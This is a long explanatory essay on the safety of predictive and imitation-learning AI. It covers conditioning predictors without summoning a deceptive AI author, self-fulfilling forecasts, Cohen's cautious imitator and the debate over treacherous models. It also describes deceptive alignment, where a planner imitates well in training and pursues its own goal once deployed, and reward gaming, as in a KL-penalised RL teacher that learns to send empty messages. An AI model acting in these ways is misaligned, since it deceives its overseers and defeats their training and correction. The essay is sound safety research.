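Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.001 to a deceptive AI already controlling what people see. As in the calculation by Lucassen and colleagues, assume that this AI, if it exists, is certain to supply the requested text. If it does not exist, humans produce the text with a probability of 0.00001. Bayes' rule gives

p(deceptive AI | text) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99.

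The developer has made a very unlikely explanation almost certain by asking for something even less likely. Adding evidence of human authorship to the prompt doesn't help if the AI could fake that evidence, as in the careful hoax from the textbook example.

The same calculation shows how unlikely a request can be before it becomes unsafe. Let m be the model's prior probability of a deceptive AI, h the probability that humans produce the text if there is no such AI, and t the highest risk that the developer will accept. The risk stays at or below t only if

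h ≥ m(1 − t) / (t(1 − m)).

This sets a floor under h:

| m | Lowest h for a 50% risk | For a 10% risk | For a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |

Hubinger and colleagues put the floor where the request is as unlikely as the deceptive AI, which corresponds to a risk of about 50%. A developer who accepts only a 1% risk is limited to much likelier requests. If the deceptive AI's probability, m, is 0.001, humans would have to meet the request at least about one time in ten. If m is 0.01, they would have to meet it every time.

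The most doubtful assumption here is that a deceptive AI would certainly supply the text. The AI would have to know about the predictor and care about fooling its users. If only one in a thousand deceptive AIs would supply it, the 99% falls to about 9%. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an AI that could anticipate the request could probably arrange for the world to match it, and they accept that the floor is lower if it could not. The numbers are hard to check because they are the model's own probabilities, which may differ greatly from the developer's. For example, a model that understands international politics well might consider a war far less likely than the developer does. A developer could try to get the model to state its probabilities for future events, but this would be harder for an imagined present.

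Repeating a request increases the risk if the runs are independent, as with the many short predictions. At 0.1% per run, 1,000 runs carry a risk of about 63%. If only the developer, and not the model, is unsure whether the text comes from a deceptive AI, the runs are fully correlated and the risk stays at 0.1%. The runs can also be partly correlated. If there is a 10% chance that the model's probability per run is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero, a single run still has a risk of 0.1%, but 1,000 runs have a risk of about 10%.

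### How much text AI already writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured AI writing in 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use as training text. The study used AI detectors and corrected for their errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

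In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share, 10%, among English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for AI text that it missed. The two figures also describe different sets of pages, because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text.

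The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10 to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the web. A study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University found the same percentage among new websites by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Among new articles, the AI share has been around half since early 2025, according to figures from the firm Graphite reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

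AI text is rarer on some kinds of site. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as WordPress.org and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Putting an address from a site with little AI text in the prompt could therefore make an AI author less likely. In the example where good work is 20 times as common in AI pages, an address from a site where 1% of pages are AI-written reduces the probability of an AI author from 69% to 17%.

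Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites account for most of the increase that Visokay and colleagues measured, and their owners presumably used ordinary chatbots. The increase makes an AI author more likely in general, but the case that a model would go on to predict a deceptive AI that controls what people see is so far purely theoretical.

### Removing AI text from the training data

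If developers removed all AI text, the model might learn that AIs exist but that their writing never reaches its training data. The model would then have no basis for predicting an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even one AI document that slipped into the data would contradict what the model had learned.

Detectors miss a lot of AI text. If AI wrote 24% of the documents, and a detector removed 90% of these along with 1% of the human documents, AI text would still make up 3% of what is left. Visokay and colleagues tested one detector that caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. At that detection rate, 21% of the remaining documents would be AI text.

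It is also hard to control what a model learns from a filter. It might learn that no AI text gets through, or that AI text gets through if it avoids the habits detectors look for. And even a filter that removed all AI-written text would not remove text that a superintelligence manipulated people into writing.

### Predicting the past

Developers could instead train the model only on text from before a certain date and ask it only about the time between that date and the present. The floor would then depend on the probability that a hidden deceptive AI would have seemed to have at that date, which should be lower than it is now. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this discards a lot of training text and limits what developers can ask for.

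Several groups have built models with an early training cutoff, mainly to study history or to test financial forecasts without hindsight. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other base models on school science questions and on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

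| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easy science questions | Continuing a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

The modern model scores far higher than two larger historical models. Part of the gap comes from the tests, which use modern language and settings, and part from the small amount of old text available.

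It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Talkie-1930 correctly names who was US president in 1936, and a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces from their data. TypewriterLM predicts text about events after 1913 less well than text about earlier ones, and the gap is much smaller for a modern model. But Luo and colleagues say removing every trace remains difficult. Fine-tuning can also bring modern material back in, so they built their example answers from words in the old documents. Fine-tuning a modern model on old text doesn't work either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which introduces a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, says that a modern model fine-tuned this way has no cutoff in the relevant sense.

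A model trained only on text up to 1913 can't predict AI safety researchers. A cutoff around 2021 would keep the field's earlier work while excluding almost all AI-generated text. Models with such cutoffs exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, describes ChronoGPT, a family with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. But Luo and colleagues report that the largest models in families with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters. That is too small to test whether the method could produce useful research.

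A developer could also train on recent text and then describe a different past in the prompt, such as a nuclear war in 2020. This keeps all the training text, but the model has learned that no such war happened. It might treat the request as fiction, or infer that a superintelligence had tampered with the record. The model's own existence is also evidence about the past, and if the model treats it as a fixed fact, every past it predicts may lead to its creation.

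### Imagining a world with less AI

Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning the model on an event that makes powerful AI less likely, such as a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, a disaster that destroys chip factories, a rise in the price of computing, or a long slump in AI research. The event does not have to be desirable, but it must not be too unlikely.

An invented example shows why. A developer wants ten years of research. The model predicts a 30% chance that a deceptive AI will appear in that time and fake the research. If none appears, humans have a 10% chance of succeeding. If the research is completed, there is then an 81% chance that it came from a deceptive AI. The developer now adds news reports of a disaster that leaves only a 1% chance of a new deceptive AI. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a deceptive AI already exists and could fake both the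 reports and the research. If the disaster had a prior probability of 5%, the risk drops to 23%. If its prior probability was 0.5%, the risk drops only to 68%, because an AI faking both is then a more likely explanation for the reports and the research than a real disaster.

Predicting only a short time ahead also makes a new AI less likely, but it makes a major result by humans less likely too.

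### Predicting an aligned AI

Another remedy is to accept that an AI may have written the text and make it more likely that this AI was aligned. The prompt could describe a world in which all the major labs build AI by some relatively safe method. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knew of such a method could use it directly, but they answer that a prompt can add conditions that may be missing in reality, such as better cooperation between labs or more thorough testing. The prompt could also include news that a certain method had worked, without giving the details. This news makes success more likely if the model assigns the method some chance of working, but if the model assigns it none, the news suggests a mistake or a deception. They consider this remedy more useful as a backup in case the attempt to exclude AI authors fails.

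Whether a predicted AI behaves well may also depend on what the training text contains about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI. They told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of two-option dilemmas. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The ordinary version chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. When the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, the rate was 31%. For the other two versions, they added synthetic documents about AIs in similar dilemmas, equal to about 1% of the training text. The rate was 51% when the AIs in these documents behaved badly and 9% when they behaved well.

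These rates are for questions that the added documents closely matched. On questions without matching documents, the good examples reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. All four versions then received the same further training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary version, so the effect of bad examples in pretraining does not simply carry over to the finished assistant.

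This is good evidence that text about AI affects what kind of AI a model predicts. The models were small, though, and the team trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, so the result does not show that a predicted AI would be safe to rely on.

The experiment also poses a problem for a developer who wants to predict AI safety researchers. Filtering out discussion of AI would remove much of these researchers' writing. Adding good examples avoids this loss, but language models wrote the added documents, many of them as research papers and news articles. Adding them puts more AI-written text into the training data, and it would break the commitment to honest labels unless the developers marked the documents as synthetic.

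### Restricting the answer or asking for less

Developers could also accept answers from any author, human or AI, but restrict them to a form that seems too narrow to do harm, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would work, because very few of the answers people want can take this form. The checking program may also have flaws, and letting a person read the proof leaves more room for manipulation.

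Asking for less is the most direct way to stay above the floor, because it makes humans more likely to produce the text. It also gives up capabilities that the model may have, and this loss grows as models approach the human ceiling. The chess example suggests that once AI produces a large share of ordinary work too, even a modest request can lead the model to predict an AI author. That author would probably be an ordinary chatbot, but the model would no longer be predicting a human.

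### Predictions that change their own outcome

A prediction can also affect what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a stock's price a year ahead for people who trade on its answer. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. The prediction is a fixed point, meaning it's correct once people have reacted to it. A prediction of a rise might have been one too.

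If a model chooses between fixed points by how accurate its prediction will be, it will favour outcomes that are easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Users would not knowingly carry out a plan that leads to disaster, but this only favours predictions that look good to them. People also can't always prevent an outcome they recognise as bad. For example, when shareholders hear that a price will fall, each is still better off selling, and their selling makes the price fall.

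Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analysed this mathematically. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true probabilities, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The loss that developers usually use in pretraining amounts to such a rule, the logarithmic score. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

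f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate at the fixed points, which are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, however, the best forecast is about 97%, which makes the true probability of a run about 94%. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome so predictable that it scores better than any of the three accurate ones, including the 10% forecast, which would be good for the bank.

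The bank example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. For questions with two outcomes, they can design a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to accurate as they like, but it has to penalize errors far more severely at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this level of accuracy.

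These results apply to a forecaster that maximises its expected score, taking its own influence into account. Training can avoid rewarding the use of that influence if it treats the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast. In the bank example, developers could repeatedly replace the forecast with the true probability that it caused. A first forecast below 60% would then end at 10%, and one above 60% would end at 90%, so the bank may still fail. Both final forecasts are accurate, and which one training reaches depends on the first forecast rather than on ease of prediction.

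Pretraining on existing text doesn't reward self-fulfilling predictions either. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that it doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence on the future, since that influence never makes a difference in the data. How the model would treat that influence is therefore an open question. Oesterheld and colleagues tested their results in simulations with simple formulas, not with language models, so the results show what a certain kind of forecaster would do but not that current models are of that kind.

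Other researchers have tried to change the incentives. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied yes-or-no questions in a model that allows for audits and found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. When people use forecasts to choose between actions, a forecaster can have an incentive to steer the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between several forecasters to remove that incentive.

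A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. To make that condition believable, developers could commit in advance to letting a random number decide whether they look at the answer, then ask for a prediction of the case in which they do not look. If that case is very rare, the model may assign a higher probability to someone having tampered with the random number than to the case arising by chance. A coin toss makes the case common enough to avoid most of this problem, but developers then have to ignore half of the answers.

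Even an unread prediction can matter if other predictors exist. If people act on another model's forecast of what this model would have said, the prediction still influences the outcome. Similar models may also make similar predictions, so a model could use its own answer as evidence about theirs. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt should describe a world with no powerful AI, aligned or not. Predicting only the past would also prevent a prediction from causing its own outcome, as long as the model correctly infers that it is not itself in the past.

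Ideally, the model would never take the effects of its predictions into account, a property that Rubi Hudson and co-authors call consequence-blindness. This property is hard to define because predictions can have so many kinds of effect, such as changing what people ask next or what they do. It's also unclear how developers would train a model to have it.

### Data from a simulation

The last major problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe is that the predictor may give some probability to its training data coming from a simulation. A future AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence its answers. If the predictor gives this possibility enough weight, whoever runs the simulations could make it predict almost anything.

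An unlikely condition makes a simulation more plausible, just as it makes a hidden deceptive AI more plausible. Suppose the model assigns a simulation a probability of 0.0001, and a simulation would produce any condition the developer asks for. Then a condition with a real-world probability of 0.0001 leaves a 50% chance of a simulation. Predicting the past can let the developer use less likely conditions before a deceptive AI becomes too plausible, because such an AI was less likely then. This doesn't help with simulations, since a simulation could include the past as well.

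Whether simulations affect the model's predictions depends on what it has learned about its "camera", the process that turns events into training data. If it predicts only what people will write and collect on the real internet, simulated text is irrelevant. If it instead considers every process that might have produced its data, simulations are among them. A model might not represent simulations, since they don't help it predict training text, but a very general method of prediction might include them anyway. A model could also consider simulations but not let them influence its predictions, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. But that would make it more like an agent with a policy of its own, which a developer hoped to avoid by using a predictor.

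Hubinger and colleagues don't report any case of a model behaving this way. They expect developers would have to examine the model's internals to rule it out, because any text in a prompt could also appear in a simulation.

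## Imitating a demonstrator and asking when unsure

Many of the dangers described so far arise because developers ask for text that nobody has written, so nobody can correct the prediction. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors have developed a more cautious approach. Their system imitates a demonstrator, a real person who stays available, and lets that person decide when it can't tell what they would do.

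### A household at a computer

In 2019, Cohen proposed an early version of the idea in *Just Imitate Humans?*. A group of people would live in a house with a computer. Developers would show them images, videos and audio files, and record everything they typed in response. A learning algorithm would then find the most probable model of the group's behavior, and developers would stop the learning once they were satisfied with it. The resulting imitators could run much faster than people and in large numbers. Cohen asked whether enough of them could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

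One commenter expected dangerous AI to arrive before a safe imitator, because an imitator must model human values accurately to be safe, while a dangerous AI needs only a rough idea of them. The commenter added that an imitator must also reproduce quirks that have nothing to do with safety or skill. Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in situations they will face, while a planner must also predict how they would respond to plans it never carries out. Cohen also thought that moderate errors about values would be tolerable, since only an extreme error would lead an imitator to model someone as indifferent to human life. Language models have since learned to imitate much human writing, but the objection concerned the higher standard of imitation accurate enough to be safe.

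Another weakness of the plan is that once the learning stops, the imitator may meet situations that the recordings did not cover, with no way to ask what the people would do.

### Acting only where the models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes the separate training phase, so the imitator keeps learning while it acts. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. At every decision, it goes through four steps.

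1. It updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, using only the decisions that the demonstrator made.
2. It ranks the models and keeps a leading set. A model belongs to this set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. Developers choose the number α.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
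4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to decide.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to send patients to hospital or home, and the imitator has two models of this doctor. When α is 0.1, both models are in the leading set.

| | Hospital | Home | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (70% probable) | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model B (30% probable) | 60% | 40% | – |
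| Ordinary Bayesian average | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If A is correct, an imitator that uses the ordinary average sends home almost twice as many patients as the doctor would. The cautious imitator sends home 10% without asking, the same share as the doctor.

The difference is greater for an action that only an unlikely model predicts. If a third model, with a probability of 1%, predicted that the doctor always prescribes a lethal dose, an imitator using the ordinary average would prescribe that dose to one patient in a hundred. The cautious imitator would never prescribe it, because models A and B give it a probability of zero. If α were small enough to include the third model in the leading set, the cautious imitator would ask about the next patient, and the doctor's answer would rule that model out.

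The doctor's answers also help to decide between A and B. Each time the doctor chooses hospital, the odds of A over B are multiplied by 1.5. After four such answers in a row, B's probability is about 8%, so B leaves the leading set and the imitator acts on A alone. But a doctor who matched B would give those four answers 13% of the time, so an α of 0.1 is too high. With α at 0.003, it would take 13 such answers in a row to exclude B.

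### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the leading set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior probability. If B is the true model, w is 30%, so the guaranteed probability is only 67% when α is 0.1 but 99% when α is 0.003.

As long as the true model is in the leading set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator also acts when asked, which brings the action's total probability to at most (1 + q) times the demonstrator's own, where q is the chance of asking. In the example, if A is correct, patients go home 13% of the time, which is 1.3 times 10%. An action that the demonstrator would never take still has zero probability.

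The next theorem limits how much the imitator asks. If qₜ is the chance of asking at decision t, then

expected value of Σ qₜ³ ≤ (number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The sum runs over infinitely many decisions, so the imitator may never stop asking, but it has to ask less and less often.

The main theorem concerns rare events over a fixed number of decisions. If the true model stays in the leading set, an event that is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator makes every decision is also unlikely when the imitator takes over. This addresses the problem of small errors that add up over a long run. But the limit on the event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm. In the example with the doctor, if B is correct and α is 0.003, the formula gives a limit below 100% for a single decision only if the event has a probability below about 10⁻⁸²³ under the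 doctor. The factor of 1 + q gives a much better limit here, since it can at most double the doctor's probability. The theorem therefore matters mainly because it proves that such a guarantee exists. Earlier theory had covered only environments that restart, which undoes the damage from mistakes.

In a small simulation, the algorithm did much better than its guarantees. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Across 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of requests, and no client quit. The theorem's limit for this case is more than 10⁴².

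However, the researchers had put the true demonstrator on the list of models, and the theorems also assume it is there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this will often be unrealistic, because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, which they can't offer in general. The rare-event theorem requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator took it, so it would not cover patients who ignore advice from a machine. The algorithm is computable in principle, but nobody can run it with a realistic list of models.

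### Models that wait for their moment

Cohen presented the algorithm as a contribution to inner alignment in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post about the paper. The post considers the possibility that some model on the list is an agent with its own aims. Such a treacherous model could predict the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction would serve those aims. The algorithm limits what this model could achieve, because the imitator acts on a prediction only if all the leading models agree on it, and the true model should be among them.

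Commenting on the Alignment Forum version, Paul Christiano asked how many questions this would take. Suppose the list contains one true model and 999 treacherous ones, each of which would make its one wrong prediction at a different decision. The imitator then has to ask at nearly every one of those decisions. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and w is extremely small for realistic models. Christiano would not be surprised if, among models that take a trillion bits to describe, the true one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. There would then be around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, treacherous models with a higher prior probability than the true one.

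Cohen expected most wrong models to make ordinary mistakes and drop out quickly. Cohen also thought the true model should be simpler than a treacherous one, which has to work out the truth and then decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a treacherous model could still be simpler, because a short program can generate a long one, such as a model of the human, and then run it. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a rule that would ask fewer questions if the human never acts at random. The number of questions would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' probability to the true model's. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought that ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, so whether the method is practical depends on how simple treacherous models are compared with the true one.

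Evan Hubinger was enthusiastic about the result but pointed out that ordinary training produces a single network, not a ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained the same way tend to behave very similarly. If they all shared a flaw, they would agree on the wrong action and the system would not ask the demonstrator. This is a serious gap between the theorem and current practice, because the guarantee depends on at least one leading model being right.

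### Four arguments that imitation could cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation learning in general, without relying on the cautious algorithm. They argue that a system that caused extinction would be a very poor imitation of any human. They also note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept extinction. Most of their paper answers the six objections.

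Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the earliest objection in 2008. He argued that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that to choose well it needs the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over the world's resources, so the part of the system that makes these choices would try to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices have no outside effects, so it has no reason to treat the outside world as something it can change. This reasoning suits a neural network in pretraining, whose outputs don't affect the text it learns from. It is weaker for a system that keeps learning while it acts, because that system's outputs change what it has to predict later.

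In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this ability would identify taking control as a way to serve its ends. Cohen and Hutter object that planning requires a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects. If the system simulates someone who wants computers manufactured, it may produce a list of emails to send, but nothing inside the imitator sends them. This reply holds for any kind of learner, but an assistant with access to an email account might well send the emails, and its safety would then depend on whether the person would have made that plan.

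A 2022 story by Gwern Branwen suggests another route, in which an imitator treats its own recent outputs as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, predicts that the AI takes over, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely unless the prompt starts such a story. Even then, they argue, the predicted author is a human who doesn't know how to take over the world and can at best describe it in outline. The argument is convincing about extinction if humans wrote the training text. It is less reassuring if the model predicts an AI author, or if imitating a fictional villain could do serious damage short of extinction.

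In Christiano's 2016 version of the worry about simulated training data, intelligent beings broadcast copies of human behaviour so that they can later insert errors that serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to copy, and that it is simpler to explain the data as coming directly from such a world, because that explanation leaves out the beings. The dispute is mostly about ideal predictors that consider every possible explanation, and a neural network may not represent such beings at all. Christiano claims only that the argument may apply to the advanced systems people will eventually build.

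### Imitating a planner

Krueger argues that a system trained to reproduce human decisions may learn to plan without human limits. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, this could happen because "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "achieve this goal as this person would", which has to include the person's habits and limitations. An imitator that learned the simpler description might behave like the person in familiar situations but seek the best possible result in a new one, which could mean taking control of everything that might interfere.

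Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data. A model in which people usually behave like people but plan perfectly in a few situations is more complicated than one in which they always behave like people. Developers are unlikely to build a dataset of only perfect plans by accident, since humans generally can't recognise such plans. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like perfect planning, since someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to prevent interruptions.

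This reply is strong for a Bayesian learner. Suppose the perfect-planner model starts out a million times more probable than the human model because it is simpler. If each ordinary human lapse is ten times as likely under the human model, six lapses cancel that advantage and twelve make the human model a million times more probable. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen had similarly told Krueger that recorded human behaviour would immediately rule out models of humans as planners who take over the world.

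Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was thinking of neural networks, which may learn in jumps. A network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, and in between it would plan without those limits. During pretraining its outputs have no effect on the world, so the danger arises mainly if developers stop training too early or let the network act while it is still learning.

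The more lasting difficulty is a situation that the data don't cover, such as having sole control of a country's power grid. A Bayesian learner would apply its best overall model there, and Cohen and Hutter have good reasons to expect that model to be human, but a network might generalise differently. The cautious algorithm handles the case better. A limited and an unlimited planner would disagree about what to do with the grid, so if both were in the leading set of models, the imitator would be likely to ask the demonstrator. A network trained in the usual way has no step for asking when models disagree.

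*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes its argument tentatively. Krueger acknowledges that errors in the imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the kind of model they use so that it doesn't plan. But that restriction would also make it harder to imitate a person who plans.

### Deception during training

The sixth argument is about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as intended during training to pursue another goal later. Hubinger and others described this possibility in a 2019 paper on learned optimisation. That paper dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter had to adapt the argument to imitation.

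In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network gives a higher probability to what the human did. Suppose the network contains a planner with a long-term goal. The planner understands that the network is in training and that a bad prediction would lead to changes in the planner's own parameters. It therefore lets the network imitate well, which keeps its goal intact, and acts on that goal once developers deploy the system. Throughout training, the network's predictions can be as good as an honest imitator's.

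Cohen and Hutter first question the planner's beliefs. Training would produce such a planner only if it helped with predictions, and each prediction is finished before the next adjustment. So the planner doesn't need the idea of a world that lasts beyond that adjustment, or of a self that survives in it. Cohen and Hutter say the original argument assumes these beliefs when it should explain why training would produce them.

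Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training should remove the planner from a deceptive network. Such a network must contain a part that works out what the human would do, and during training the planner only approves the result. Because the planner always gives the same answer, it contributes nothing, so training should replace it with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to better use. The planner can't prevent this, because approving or refusing doesn't give it enough control over how a large number of parameters change. If the planner shares its parameters with the imitating part, they expect it to fade anyway, just as a network that has learned to identify pictures and musicians gets worse at musicians when it then trains only on pictures. They say that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the design of the network.

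The argument about parameters does not apply to a Bayesian learner. Bayes' rule changes the probability of each model but doesn't alter the models. If an honest and a deceptive model make the same predictions, no amount of data changes their relative odds. Those odds depend on how probable each model was at the start, which Christiano and Cohen could not agree on, and the protection has to come from asking the demonstrator.

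The argument has force for neural networks, but it is incomplete. Imitating people requires some ability to plan, so training would preserve a planner that also helped to predict human plans. Only the part that makes it deceive would be useless, and that part might be small and slow to disappear. The argument about beliefs is also weaker for a language model than for other imitators, because its training text includes explanations of how developers train language models. Knowing these facts makes one of the steps to deception easier, though it doesn't give the model a lasting goal. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation, and they consider sufficiently capable long-term planners, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, a serious danger.

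### Why prediction may be the easiest goal to instil

Hubinger and colleagues take deception seriously but still think that predictive models have the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. In the 2021 forum discussion, Hubinger explained that a deceptive system can have almost any final goal, including a very simple one, because deception makes it behave well in training whatever that goal is. An honest system has to contain the intended goal itself, so deception has a greater advantage when the intended goal is more complicated.

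Suppose that the simplest deceptive goal takes 10 bits to specify and everything else about the two systems is equally complex. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits, a learner that halves the prior probability for each extra bit favours the deceptive system by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰. If the intended goal is prediction and takes 20 bits, the factor is only 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The learner still favours the deceptive system, so a short goal reduces the problem without removing it. These numbers are invented, and it is uncertain how closely neural network training follows such a rule.

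The intended predictor also has to be myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can without trying to make later predictions easier. A predictor that optimized for its future accuracy might, in the extreme, try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions.

Training on prediction is not enough to show that developers have obtained such a system. Hubinger and colleagues write that if they knew nothing else about a model, they could not safely do anything with it, since it could behave in any way outside its training data. Counterfactual requests are particularly hard to check, since two models could agree on every real document and disagree completely about what researchers would write after a war that never took place. Cohen's demonstrator reduces this problem because a real person can answer when the models disagree. But this works only for situations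 the person can face, which excludes cases like the imaginary war.

### A penalty for departing from an imitator

An imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers may want to train the imitator further on a reward. They usually add a KL penalty to keep the new system close to the imitator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that this procedure approximates a Bayesian update of the original model with the reward as evidence, so it can count as a form of conditioning. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the penalty may not restrain a strong optimiser.

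The penalty measures the system's KL divergence from the imitator, which can differ greatly from its divergence from the person. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out and assigns it a probability of 1%. A system that matches the imitator takes the action 1% of the time and incurs no penalty, although its KL divergence from the person is infinite. A system that always takes the action incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms), which a large reward can easily outweigh.

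Their main theorem extends this to whole strategies. For any model of the human, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then earns as much reward as possible. Every past observation fits both versions equally well. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, an ideal Bayesian imitator gives it at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's probability. An optimiser can wait for the event and then follow the variant for the rest of its existence, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits. If the highest rewards come from seizing control of the reward itself, that strategy is catastrophic, even if no human in the data would consider it.

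More training data helps surprisingly little. It uses up the simplest new events, so the simplest one left takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the only actions that become more likely are then the ones that maximise reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

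Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. Mixtral, an open model, played a student in a conversation without further training, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. With a fixed KL budget of 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages, which made the student's replies empty too. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, and later ones used very little.

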